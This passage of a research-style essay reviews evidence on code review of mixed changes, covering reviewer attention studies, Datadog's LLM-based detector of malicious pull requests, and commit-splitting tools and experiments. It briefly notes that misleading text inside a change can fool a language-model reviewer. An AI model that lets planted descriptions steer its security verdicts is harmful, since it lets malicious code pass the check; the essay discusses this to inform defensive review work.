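So a prompt mainly helps people who already know what the flaw looks like. This is a problem for mixed changes, because the consequential edit is often specific to one organisation. In the shop example above, a reviewer who doesn't know the refund policy could read the line with the refund limit carefully, even after a security warning, and see nothing wrong.

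Evidence from real projects is a little more encouraging. *Less is More* and the 2021 experiment used artificial code, while *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) is a study of Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. The researchers identified 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect and 239 security defects that reviewers had missed. These counts can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because the researchers found the successes by searching 404,878 reviews for keywords and took the failures from the project's bug database. Defects that nobody has discovered yet are in neither group. Still, the 516 successes show that review stops a considerable number of security defects.

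### Whether one problem hides another

A popular explanation for missed edits is that a conspicuous problem elsewhere takes up some of the limited attention a reviewer needs to find the hidden edit. Reviewers themselves often describe it that way. Of the participants in the 2021 experiment who never found the negative-number flaw, nine said they had focused on other aspects of the code, and another eight had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

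Braz and colleagues had planted the ordinary bug, so they could test whether it distracted people from the security flaw. If it had, participants who found the bug should have missed the flaw more often than the rest. The researchers found no significant relationship between finding the bug and missing the flaw, either overall or for each flaw separately.

Fregnan and colleagues made the same check on their two defects. Of their 106 participants, 52 found the corner case and 50 found the missing `break`. If finding one had no bearing on finding the other, about 25 people should have found both:

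106 × (52/106) × (50/106) ≈ 24.5

The actual number was 26.

Good reviewers find more defects of every kind, though, so those who find one defect should also be more likely to find another. In both checks, this could hide any tendency for the first defect to distract reviewers from the second. A stronger test is to show reviewers the first defect instead of waiting to see who finds it.

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested how an existing comment pointing out a bug affects what reviewers find, in an experiment with 85 developers. A comment about a kind of bug that reviewers usually overlook reminded them to look for it, and they were no worse at finding other kinds. The researchers had expected reviewers to look for more bugs of the same type at the expense of other types.

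All three results count against the simple version of the distraction account, in which noticing one problem makes a reviewer miss the next. They don't establish what happens in a large mixed change. Reviewers were given at most about 300 lines of code in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, and about half that in the 2021 experiment. Reviewing a pull request with 4,000 lines and thirty open comments is a very different task. Braz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to large changes or to changes that address more than one issue.

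The 2021 experiment also provides weak evidence that asking reviewers a narrow question can lead them to overlook other bugs. No one who missed the ordinary bug the first time reported it on a second look. But the researchers had just told them about a vulnerability, and some may have seen the bug and not thought it worth mentioning.

For small changes, the better-supported explanation is that reviewers overlook what they aren't looking for or don't recognise. For large ones, the sparser comments and the effect of file position suggest that reviewers also run short of attention. Telling them to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to achieve much. A separate pass with one specific question, such as whether any edit removes a check or exposes data, is closer to the instruction that worked in *Less is More*. Reviewers should also write any suspicion in the pull request, since it may remind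 the next reviewer to look for the problem, and Spadini and colleagues' evidence suggests it won't make that person's review worse.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired or bored, so it should be well suited to long diffs. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, built one for its own use. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes how it works. A large language model, the kind of AI system that coding agents run on, receives the diff and information about the author and the repository. It classifies the change as benign or malicious and explains why in writing, and the company's security engineers receive an alert. Datadog also offers the system to customers, and all the performance figures that follow come from Datadog.

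On a test collection of hundreds of pull requests, Lamb and colleagues report an accuracy of over 99.3%. Accuracy is misleadingly high here because malicious changes are so rare. If 95 of every 100 changes are benign, a program that calls everything benign is 95% accurate and catches nothing. The researchers therefore also report a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes the system catches and the share of benign ones it lets through. If the system let through practically all the benign changes, it must have caught about 87% of the malicious ones (the average of 87 and 100 is 93.5) and missed roughly one in eight.

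Lamb and colleagues put the rate of false alarms at 0.03%, down from more than 10% in early versions. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so false alarms fell from about a thousand a week to about three. Engineers who get a thousand false alarms a week will ignore the real one. The 0.03% is listed with the test results, but a test set of hundreds of changes can't produce so low a figure, because a single false alarm among 500 changes is already 0.2%. The number presumably comes from the months in which the system ran on the company's own code.

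The system also caught every malicious commit in the company's collection of known attacks on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. This is weak evidence that it would catch new attacks, because the developers built their test data from real attacks and used it to improve the system. They don't describe a separate set of changes kept back for a final test.

In early tests, the model too did worse on large changes, though it judged small samples of code well. Datadog therefore divided long diffs into chunks, preferably at the boundary between two files and otherwise at the end of a line. The model judges each chunk separately, and the whole change gets the most severe verdict, so one malicious chunk is enough to mark it as malicious.

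Reviewing a diff in chunks removes the disadvantage of being in the last file, because every chunk gets a fresh reading. But the model may no longer see two related edits together. For example, neither of ETHcode's two decisive lines looks very suspicious without the other. Applying the most severe chunk verdict to the whole change also increases false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged one chunk in a thousand, it would wrongly flag nearly 10% of changes with a hundred chunks. Datadog also limits how far the system divides a diff, to control the running time. A team that uses such a tool should find out what happens to a change that reaches the limit, and whether the tool reports it.

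A change's description can help an automated reviewer. Datadog ran its system on the commit behind an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used add-on for GitHub's automation service. The attacker had used a stolen access token to insert code that collected passwords and keys. The model's explanation listed the misleading commit message as a warning sign. But text inside a change can mislead a language model as well as a person, so a clean verdict doesn't prove that the change is safe.

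Lamb and colleagues don't report detection rates for different sizes of change, or with and without a description. A team can roughly estimate these rates for its own tool using past changes that turned out to contain a serious defect, plus harmless ones of similar length. It would run the tool on each change twice, once with the original description and once without. A few dozen changes won't give precise rates, but they should show whether the tool fails badly on long diffs or relies too heavily on the author's description.

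Datadog's system also checks only for malicious changes. It would probably have passed the higher refund limit in the shop example, because the edit looks like ordinary business. General-purpose AI reviewers cover a wider range of problems but don't necessarily direct people to the important ones, and the extra minor comments that result can make a review look thorough. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more low-severity issues than reviewers without it, but no more high-severity ones.

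## Splitting a change into reviewable parts

Splitting a mixed change gives each purpose its own diff. An edit that fits none of the purposes is left over, so the reviewer sees it by itself instead of in the middle of a long file. Whoever splits the change has to group the edits by purpose, put the groups in a workable order, and check that together they reproduce the original change exactly.

### Splitting by hand

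In the shop example, the reviewer's list already gives the groups: the rename, the fix with its test, and the unexplained refund limit. Dividing the diff takes a little more care because diff tools show neighbouring edits as one block, called a hunk. The hunk in `shipping.py` contains both the function's new name and the check for a missing address, so whoever splits the change has to separate those lines.

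The rename has to come before the fix, because the fix's test calls `shipping_label()` and would otherwise fail. The rename's two edits have to stay together, or `print_orders.py` would call a function that doesn't exist. The refund limit doesn't depend on the other changes, so it can go anywhere, including in a separate pull request.

Git, the program that records the history of most software projects, lets an author split a commit after making it:

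```
git branch original        # keep the unsplit version under a name
git rebase -i <commit>^    # mark the commit "edit" in the list that opens
git reset HEAD^            # undo the commit but leave its edits in the files
git add -p                 # choose the edits for one part
git commit                 # repeat the last two commands for each part
git rebase --continue
git diff original HEAD     # should print nothing
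```

`git add -p` skips new files, which are easy to forget because they need a plain `git add`. The last command compares the final code with the original and would reveal a missing file.

That comparison enforces a rule that researchers write down more formally. Let E be the set of edits in the original change and P₁, …, Pₖ the parts. Tao and Kim require that no part is empty, that no edit appears in two parts, and that the parts together contain every edit:

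P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₖ = E

Jiang and colleagues also treat the parts as a sequence. If V₀ is the code before the change, applying the parts in turn gives

Vᵢ = apply(Vᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ),

and the last version, Vₖ, has to be identical to the code that the original change produced.

A reviewer who approves the parts relies on this rule. If the merged code contains an edit that was missing from the parts, nobody has read it. Tools do lose edits. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) gave four AI agents 800 combined changes from real Python projects to split. The most reliable agent assigned every hunk exactly once in 798 of them, and the least reliable in 550. Before scoring, the benchmark put any missing hunks into an extra part at the end. A reviewer can do the same, and should probably read that part first.

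### Keeping the code running after each part

Linux developers have long required contributors to split their work. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks for one logical change per patch, even if that change touches many files. A new programming interface and a driver that uses it should be separate patches. A patch may depend on another if its description mentions the dependency.

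The kernel must also build and run after every patch in a series. One reason is `git bisect`, a command that finds the commit that introduced a fault. It picks a version in the middle of the history for the developer to test, discards the half that cannot contain that commit, and repeats. For a pull request with 43 commits, like ETHcode's, this takes at most six tests, but the developer can't check for the fault in a version that doesn't run.

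Contributors also benefit from splitting their changes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* warns that people will probably pass over a patch that fixes a critical security bug, rearranges some structures and reformats the code, and so lose the fix. It also warns against splitting too finely, citing a developer who once posted the edits to a single file as 500 separate patches.

Splitting a finished change usually creates intermediate versions that nobody has run. The command `git rebase -i --exec "make test"` runs the project's tests after each commit and stops at the first failure. It also executes code from the change, so a reviewer who doesn't yet trust the change should run it in an isolated environment.

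### Grouping edits by their connections

Tao and Kim automated the grouping step for Java. Their program treats each changed line as a node in a graph and draws an edge between two nodes in any of these cases:

- both lines changed only in their formatting
- one line depends on the other
- the two lines changed in a similar way

Each connected component of the graph, meaning a set of lines that the edges link directly or through other lines, becomes one part.

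The program finds formatting changes by comparing an ordinary diff with a diff of the code's grammatical structure. If a line appears only in the ordinary diff, the edit to it didn't change what the code means. The program finds dependencies through program slicing, which traces backwards from each changed line to all the lines that could affect the values there.

The rule about similar changes groups edits that share a purpose but don't depend on each other. It links new methods with similar names, and edits of the same type that add or remove nearly the same text. In Commons Math, a mathematics library, one change added `.clone()` to five `return` statements to protect stored numbers from corruption. The five lines don't depend on each other, but the rule groups them into one part because the added text is identical.

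Tao and Kim's own example, slightly simplified, contains three parts:

```diff
+addComponentX(...);
+addComponentY(...);

 int x = 0;
-x = 3;
-y = foo(x);
+y = foo(x) + 100;
+z = bar(y);
+System.out.print(z);

-if(k == 1){
+if(k == 1)
+{
     return obj;
 }
```

| Part | Edits | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two `addComponent` lines | Similar names |
| 2 | The edits to `x`, `y` and `z`, and the new `print` line | Dependency |
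| 3 | The moved bracket | Formatting |

In the middle part, `y` depends on `x`, `z` depends on `y`, and the printed output depends on `z`. That chain keeps the deletion of `x = 3` in the same part as the `print` line, although the two lines share no variable. The deletion is easy to skim over, but it makes `foo` receive 0 instead of 3.

The benefit to a reviewer is clearest in the two JFreeChart changes whose messages explained none of their edits. Revision 1366 changed 12 lines in one file. The program divided it into three parts, one of which was a single line that set a field to true instead of false. Revision 1801 changed 64 lines in one file, and the program divided it into two parts. One was a single line that added missing parentheses to a condition.

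Parentheses like these can reverse a condition's result, because Java evaluates "and" (`&&`) before "or" (`||`). If `a` is false and `c` is true, then `a && b || c` is true, but `a && (b || c)` is false. Both JFreeChart edits were improvements, but an equally small edit can be harmful.

To test the program, three people (Tao and two graduate students from outside the project) divided all 78 mixed changes in the sample by hand and agreed on one correct split for each. The program produced exactly the same parts for 54 of them, or 69%. Its success rate was lowest on Commons Math, at 53% (10 of 19), and between 73% and 76% on the other projects.

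Exact agreement is a strict standard, since a split with one line out of place counts as a failure. But the test was lenient in using only changes already known to be mixed, so the score doesn't measure how often the program would needlessly divide a single-purpose change.

Tao and Kim give several causes for the 24 failures. Sometimes the program separated edits that belonged together. Two new Commons Math methods, `operateTranspose` and `isTransposable`, served the same feature, but neither depended on the other and their names weren't similar enough. In another case, a developer removed an unnecessary `(long)` from one line and an unnecessary `(int)` from another, and the program didn't classify these as the same kind of edit. It also left trivial removals of `this` mixed in with more important edits. The tool that compared grammatical structure was also unreliable on very small pieces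 of code.

### Harmful lines that depend on the legitimate edit

A more serious limitation for security is that the program does the wrong thing even when it works as designed. Suppose the fix in the shop example had contained one more line:

```diff
+    if order.address is None:
+        order.paid = True
+        return "Collect in store"
```

The new line marks any order without an address as paid. It runs only if the check above it succeeds, so it depends on the fix and stays in the same part. The refund limit is unrelated to the other edits, so it would get its own part.

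Splitting by dependency therefore separates out edits that are unrelated to the rest of the change, but it doesn't show that the edits left together are all needed. The reviewer still has to check whether each line in a part is necessary for the stated purpose. The crash would stay fixed without `order.paid = True`, so that line needs an explanation.

Connected components can also join innocent edits with different purposes. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from shadow-maint, which maintains Linux's account-management tools. One edit removed `const` from a variable's declaration to stop a compiler warning. The other replaced a call to `getspnam` with a call to `getpwnam`, which looks up a different record about the user. Both edits involve the same variable, so a program that follows dependencies groups the routine edit with the consequential one.

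### ClusterChanges and its successors

*Helping developers help themselves*, by Barnett, Bird and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as Tao and Kim's work and describes ClusterChanges, a tool Microsoft built for its own reviewers. It groups blocks of changed lines, mainly by linking definitions and uses. If a change alters both a function and a line that calls it, the tool puts the two edits together. It also groups two altered lines that use the same function, if that function is defined elsewhere in a changed file. ClusterChanges keeps all edits within one method together, whether or not they are connected, so a harmful line would end up in the same part as an unrelated fix if both were in the same method.

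ClusterChanges labels a part "trivial" if it lies entirely within one method, or consists of one block outside any method. *Helping Developers Help Themselves* found that nearly 42% of 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office 2013 had more than one non-trivial part. Of 20 developers who looked at the splits of their own changes, 16 agreed with the non-trivial parts. But on average about a third of the changed methods were in trivial parts, and *UTANGO* (2022) notes that a tool that ignores these parts can miss mixed purposes. The shop's refund limit would be in a trivial part, so a reviewer using such a tool should take "trivial" to describe how far an edit extends, not what it does.

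Tao and Kim also mention that ClusterChanges considers only added and modified lines, while their program considers deletions too. Deleted lines alone can cause a problem, as they did in OpenSSH.

Later methods add more kinds of evidence. Flexeme and UTango cluster the edits using graphs of the program's dependencies. Flexeme also uses variable names, and UTango uses a neural network trained on earlier commits. HD-GNN uses a neural network to look for less obvious dependencies. The newest methods use language models to infer the purpose of each edit. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) describes a method in which one model proposes groupings based on explicit dependencies in the code, another proposes groupings based on implicit ones, and a third reconciles the two proposals.

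Atomizer, the method from Zhu and colleagues, first reduces the diff to small groups of dependent edits, with just enough surrounding code to understand them. A language model then describes what each group changes, how that affects the program, and why the developer probably wanted it. It combines groups with matching purposes, reviews the result, and removes anything that doesn't fit, in up to three rounds.

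Zhu and colleagues compared Atomizer with six other methods on C# commits that researchers had made by joining two or three single-purpose commits. The scores are for the changed statements that each method put in the right group:

| Method | Main evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges | Definitions and uses | 10.9% |
| Herzig and Zeller | Hand-written rules | 28.3% |
| Flexeme | Dependencies and names | 33.0% |
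| Variant of Flexeme | Dependencies and Herzig and Zeller's rules | 34.8% |
| UTango | Learned from dependencies and nearby code | 45.4% |
| HD-GNN | Learned, including hidden dependencies | 50.5% |
| Atomizer | Purpose inferred by a language model | 57.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with Tao and Kim's 69%, which is the share of whole changes that came out exactly right. The paper that reports these figures also gives Atomizer a much higher score, 96.7%, on a more generous measure that counts unchanged statements as well. If a commit has 95 unchanged statements and 5 changed ones, a method that groups 3 of the 5 correctly scores 60% on the changed statements but 98% on all of them. The score on changed statements alone is more useful for choosing a tool.

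Atomizer's advantage over HD-GNN is largest on large commits, where reviewers need the most help. HD-GNN's score fell from 53.7% on the smallest commits to 41.4% on the largest, while Atomizer's stayed between about 58% and 60%. Atomizer processed an average C# commit in 48 seconds for about five cents.

Zhu and colleagues present Atomizer as able to separate the two shadow-maint edits, but this is hard to reconcile with its first step. That step groups changed statements that depend on one another into units, which later steps move but never divide. As described, this method too could leave a harmful line attached to the fix if the line depends on it.

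### How well agents split real changes

Commits that researchers have joined artificially are probably easier to separate than real mixed changes, because their parts tend to involve different files and names. Lin and colleagues tested this with a simple program that groups edits by the words they contain. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means the grouping matches the developers' and 0 is the average for random grouping. The program scored 0.33 higher on artificial changes than on real ones.

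Atomizer did slightly better on real commits than on artificial ones, scoring 61.6% for C# and 64.7% for Java. But Zhu and colleagues describe the collection of real commits as small, so this result doesn't outweigh the larger comparison.

Lin and colleagues made each of their 800 test changes by combining two to eight consecutive commits by the same developer into one diff. The agents had to recover the original commits without seeing their messages or boundaries. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, scored 0.46. GLM-5 scored 0.43, MiniMax 0.31 and Kimi 0.29. Making one part per file scored 0.34, better than two of the four agents.

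Grouping edits by file can combine unrelated edits and separate related ones, though it is a reasonable first guess. In 35% of the changes, at least one file contained edits from different commits, and about 60% of the original commits touched more than one file. The agents made similar mistakes, typically grouping unrelated edits because they were in the same file, or attaching a test or helper to the nearest edit instead of the one it supported. Grouping unrelated edits from the same file is the more dangerous mistake for a reviewer, because an unexplained edit next to a fix looks like part of the fix.

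A low score doesn't necessarily mean a split is useless, because developers could reasonably have grouped the same edits differently. Lin and colleagues therefore also undid each part on its own and noted which tests failed. If the parts are well separated, each failure should occur for only one of them. On the 151 changes where this test was possible, this held for 91.7% of the failures with GPT-5.4's parts and 92.2% with the developers' own commits. The best agent's splits were thus about as good as the developers' for undoing one piece of work without disturbing another. However, this measure depends on tests, and the edit a reviewer most needs to find may not have one.

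### RucTangle

Nearly all the splits in *AtomicCommitBench* applied cleanly, meaning Git could add the parts to the code one after another without a conflict. But the code may not run when only some of the parts have been added. RucTangle, a method Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026, requires that it does. The method works on Python projects, so it counts the code as running if pytest, a widely used testing tool, can find and load the project's tests, even if those tests fail.

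The example is a small patch with three edits that adjust a program's logging and switch its default storage system. Edit A changes the logging level. Edit B replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite` in a dictionary (a lookup table) of storage systems. Edit C changes the name of the default system from `local` to `sqlite`. When the program starts, it looks up the default name in the dictionary.

| Edits applied | In the dictionary | Default name | Does it load? |
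|---|---|---|---|
| Neither B nor C | `local` | `local` | Yes |
| B only | `sqlite` | `local` | No |
| C only | `local` | `sqlite` | No |
| B and C | `sqlite` | `sqlite` | Yes |

Edits B and C therefore have to be in the same commit. Whichever came first would make the program look for an entry that isn't there. Edit A can have its own commit. A developer could split B and C safely by adding `sqlite` to the dictionary, changing the default, and then removing `local`, but all three steps would serve the same purpose, so separating them would help a reviewer little.

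RucTangle arrives at a grouping like this by trial and error:

1. An agent examines the patch and the project, groups the edits by purpose, and proposes an ordered list of commits with a message for each. It can divide a large edit, such as a new file that contains several features.
2. RucTangle checks that every edit appears in exactly one commit. It then applies the commits in order and checks after each one that the code runs.
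3. If a check fails, RucTangle uses the error message to try a different order. A complaint about a missing module, for instance, may mean that the commit which adds the module should come earlier.
4. If reordering doesn't solve the problem, the agent gets the plan and the error and can regroup, reorder or divide the edits. It has up to two attempts.
5. If the code still doesn't run, RucTangle merges the failing commit with the next one, and with later ones if necessary, until it does.

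After every adjustment, RucTangle repeats the checks. Jiang and colleagues ran it on 131 patches that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 100 Python repositories, and compared it with four other methods:

| Method | Average number of commits | Every version runs | Tests broken along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| One commit per hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
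| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer, adapted for Python | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

Armchr is an open-source tool that combines dependency analysis with a language model. Between 20.6% and 37.4% of the histories from the four other methods contained at least one version that wouldn't run.

RucTangle's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the last step guarantees it. If the finished patch runs, merging enough commits will always produce a history that runs, even if it ends up as a single commit. The better evidence is that only one of the 131 patches ended up as a single commit, and the median was eight. The last column gives the average share of the tests that passed at the end but had stopped working at some point in the sequence. It is also informative, because RucTangle didn't use those test results to choose its commits.

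Requiring each part to run lets a reviewer try it out and see what it does. But the requirement also favors keeping dependent edits together, and RucTangle's last step may merge commits with different purposes just to make the code run. A team using a tool like this should have it report which commits it merged for that reason, so the reviewer can check them for a second purpose.

### Finding a fault with the help of the parts

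Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a split history helps an agent repair a fault. They used the 453 agent-written patches that had broken previously passing tests. RucTangle split each patch and used `git bisect` to find the commit that had probably caused the failure. A different agent then tried to repair the code with or without this information. A repair counted as successful if the broken tests passed again and no other test stopped passing.

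| Repairing model | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |

The top two models tried all 453 patches three times each. The other four tried a sample of 150 patches once, so their results are less certain. GPT-6-Luna's decline from 75 repairs to 73 may well be due to chance.

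The three models with the lowest success rates gained the most. Similarly, in *AtomicCommitBench*, hints about dependencies improved the splits of the two weaker agents but made no significant difference to the two stronger ones. Such information may help less when an agent can work it out from the code.

All six models fixed the original failures more often when they had the history, but five of them also broke other tests more often. With the history, GPT-6-Luna fixed all the original failures in 79.3% of attempts, up from 70.7%, but it broke other tests in 43.3% of attempts, up from 34.0%. A team that checks only whether the reported fault is gone would miss that second increase and conclude that the history had helped this model considerably.

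It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the splitting. Along with RucTangle's commits, the agents received the result of `git bisect`, which identifies the likely culprit and is a strong hint in itself. Atomizer's and Armchr's commits came without this hint and helped the two main models less. When Jiang and colleagues merged some of RucTangle's commits at random to halve their number, Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%. But the commit identified by `git bisect` also became larger and less specific, so this test doesn't separate the effect of splitting from that of the hint either.

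The experiment included no human reviewers and no hostile edits, and a failing test had already revealed every fault. A reviewer looking for a hidden edit usually has no failing test to start from, and `git bisect` can't search without some way to tell good versions from bad ones.

The messages that a splitting tool writes can mislead an agent repairing the code, as one case from the experiment shows. An agent working on a project called poethepoet had deleted the code that put line breaks at the end of the program's help text, which broke eight tests. RucTangle found the right commit, but its message for that commit called the line breaks "redundant" and claimed that other code already handled them. In one attempt, the repairing agent found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed to restore it. Each time, it went back to the message and wondered whether the tests were wrong instead, until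 it ran out of steps without changing anything. In another attempt with the same message, it had similar doubts but restored the code, and all eight tests passed.

The message had described a fault as a deliberate improvement, although nobody intended to deceive. A tool that splits a patch into eight commits also writes eight new descriptions, all of them guesses about someone else's work. The reviewer has to check each description against the code, and should also compare it with the author's original description to catch any purpose the author never mentioned.

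## Whether splitting helps reviewers

Splitting a change takes time, and an automatic tool can split it wrongly. The effort is easier to justify if reviewers catch more problems in the parts than in the whole, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Two controlled experiments have compared reviews of the same code whole and in parts. In one, participants answered questions about a change better when they saw it in parts, but in the other, participants found about as many defects either way.

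### Answering questions about a change

Tao and Kim tested the parts their program had produced on 18 computer science students, most of them graduate students. Each student reviewed six mixed changes file by file and another six part by part. Half the students reviewed the first six in parts while the others reviewed them by file, and the groups switched methods for the other six. This let the researchers compare each student's two scores, so differences in ability mattered less.

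The students wrote answers to questions rather than looking for defects, and the researchers graded the answers. Many of the tasks only required a summary of the change or of the issues it addressed. Two required students to say what a long series of edits had in common and whether any edit didn't fit the pattern.

The students scored an average of 9.40 points when reviewing by part and 7.94 when reviewing by file, an improvement of 18%. If splitting made no difference, a gain that large would occur only about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01). The students also took longer when reviewing by part, spending 40.6 minutes on six changes compared with 35.9. They scored 0.23 points per minute by part and 0.22 by file, so the extra time may explain much of the higher score. However, the difference in time could easily be due to chance.

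The comparison also favored splitting. The students saw only changes that the program had split correctly, which excluded nearly a third of the mixed ones. Someone who has to describe the issues in a change can guess from seeing three parts that there are probably three issues. The marking scheme also relied partly on the same splits. Reviewers get the same hint about the number of issues, which is a real benefit when the split is right, but it helps more with working out what a change is for than with judging whether the code is correct.

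Only one of the twelve tasks was explicitly about whether anything in the change was problematic. That task used the Ant change with the half-finished rename. The published scores combine all the tasks, so it isn't clear whether splitting helped anyone find that mistake.

### Finding planted defects

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues tested defect-finding directly. They divided 12 professional developers and 16 students into two equal groups with similar experience. Everyone first wrote three small features for JPacman, a Java arcade game of about 3,000 lines, to learn the code. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files. The change gave one enemy new behavior and also moved a method from all the enemies into their shared parent class.

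One group received all of this as a single pull request, and the other received the feature and the refactoring as two separate ones. The researchers had planted three defects and asked everyone to check that the code worked correctly.

| | Unsplit | Split | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

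A false alarm here is a comment that reports a defect where there is none.

Each group had 42 chances to find a defect (14 people with three defects each). The unsplit group took 48% of them and the split group 40%, a difference of about 7 percentage points against splitting. The 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.476 × 0.524 / 42 + 0.405 × 0.595 / 42) ≈ 0.21,

or 21 points either way. The true effect could therefore plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 28 points and a gain of 14. The experiment makes it unlikely that splitting raises the detection rate for defects like these by 20 points or more, but it can't exclude a gain of 10 or a loss of 20.

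This formula treats the 42 chances as independent, although a good reviewer tends to find several defects. Using each person's total instead gives a margin of 0.58 defects out of three, or 19 points, so assuming independence makes little difference here.

Only one of the 28 participants found the third defect. It therefore provides almost no information about which presentation works better, and the comparison depends on the other two defects. The result is also discouraging, because the change was short, the reviewers had just practised on the same program, and they knew they were supposed to check for errors.

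The drop in false alarms is the one result in the table that counts as statistically significant, and it is weaker than it looks. The published averages and spreads fit six people in the unsplit group and one in the split group, each raising a single false alarm. Fisher's exact test, a method suited to counts this small, gives p ≈ 0.08 for six people out of 14 against one out of 14. The researchers also chose not to correct for multiple tests. They ran six on comments and timings alone, and if splitting had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be

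1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26,

assuming that the tests were independent. So splitting may well reduce false alarms, but somebody needs to test it again.

Recordings of the participants' screens offer a possible explanation. Reviewers of the split change looked up more of the surrounding code, and all but three of them did so repeatedly, for instance by following a chain of method calls. One reviewer of the unsplit change wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method. Looking at the other classes that used it would have prevented this false alarm. But one of the researchers interpreted the recordings and could see whether each participant had one pull request or two, which may have influenced the interpretation.

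Neither experiment supports scheduling less time to review a split change. Reviewers given split changes took slightly longer in Tao and Kim's experiment and about the same time in the JPacman experiment.

### Why both results can be right

A reviewer can understand what an edit is for and still miss a mistake in it. In the shop example, a reviewer who sees the split change knows that two lines belong to the fix for missing addresses, but still has to work out whether those lines check the right field.

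Splitting works well for exposing an edit that serves none of the stated purposes. The JPacman change had no such edit, since everything in it fit into either the feature pull request or the refactoring one. Each defect still sat among legitimate code, so reviewers had to recognise the mistake itself, and splitting gave them little help with that. It would help more with the shop's refund limit, because that edit serves none of the stated purposes.

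This explanation does not fully account for the results, because Di Biase and colleagues also asked four questions about the purpose of the change, and splitting made no significant difference there either. But their questions were much easier than Tao and Kim's. Participants only had to say whether the change affected things like the enemy's behavior or the game's display, and people in both groups could do that. Tao and Kim also asked about more changes and had each student work with both split and unsplit changes. These differences made their study better able to detect a difference in understanding.

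Smaller diffs might also help reviewers because there is less to keep in mind at once. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, asked 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, to review one small change and two larger ones with planted defects. The reviewers found a larger share of the defects in the small change. But the small change was a separate piece of work, whereas splitting a large change leaves the same amount of code to read. In Rahman and colleagues' data on real pull requests, the smallest ones didn't have the fewest later bugs.

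Baum and colleagues also found that people with a larger working memory were somewhat better at finding defects that require combining information from several places in the code. Splitting a change could make those defects harder to find if it puts those places in different parts. Reading the complete diff once after reviewing the parts is a sensible precaution, though neither experiment tested it.

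Both experiments differed greatly from the situation that makes a hidden edit dangerous. The largest change in either had about 100 lines, compared with ETHcode's 4,000. The JPacman reviewers had no time limit, and Tao and Kim's students weren't trying to end an outage. Di Biase and colleagues planted their defects, but they were testing whether people find ordinary functional errors, not whether they notice an edit designed to escape attention.

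### Evidence since 2025

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of either experiment. The closest later studies don't measure how many defects reviewers find.

Much of the current interest is in stacked changes, where each change builds on the one below it and reviewers see one layer's diff at a time. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announced built-in support in July 2026. It quotes the technology chief of TED, the conference organisation, who credits stacks with faster and more accurate reviews, but this is one customer's impression and the announcement includes no measurements.

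*How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 401,256 changes from 15 repositories. Stacked changes took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size. The gap was widest for very large changes. In ONAP, one of the three groups of projects, changes of under 100 lines took about equally long whether stacked or single. Some delay is unavoidable because a stacked change can't merge before the ones beneath it.

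These figures don't show that splitting slows a project down. The researchers compared one layer of a stack with an unrelated change of the same size. To test for a slowdown, they would have needed to compare a whole stack with the same work in one piece. They also didn't count defects. They did find that for 33.5% of stacked changes, the commit underneath changed during review. This matters to reviewers because someone who approved an upper layer early may have read it against code that was later revised.

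*XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes how engineers used AI agents to fix bugs in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. The agents' unrestricted fixes often ran to hundreds of lines, and requiring small, single-purpose patches worked far better. With a compact patch and a minimal failing test, an expert could confirm within seconds that the bug was real. The report is based on the engineers' experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the failing test probably explains much of the benefit. Confirming that a bug exists is also much easier than confirming that the patch does nothing besides fix it.

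Researchers who build tools for regrouping or splitting diffs have mostly asked developers for their opinions. In *CG-Diff* (2026), seven developers reviewed one pull request on GitHub and another in a tool that arranges edits by which functions call which. They then described how the two compared and how confident they were that they had seen most of the code. In *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning*, four developers rated the tool's explanations for its splits. Such ratings can help improve a tool, but a reviewer can find an explanation clear and convincing and still miss a defect.

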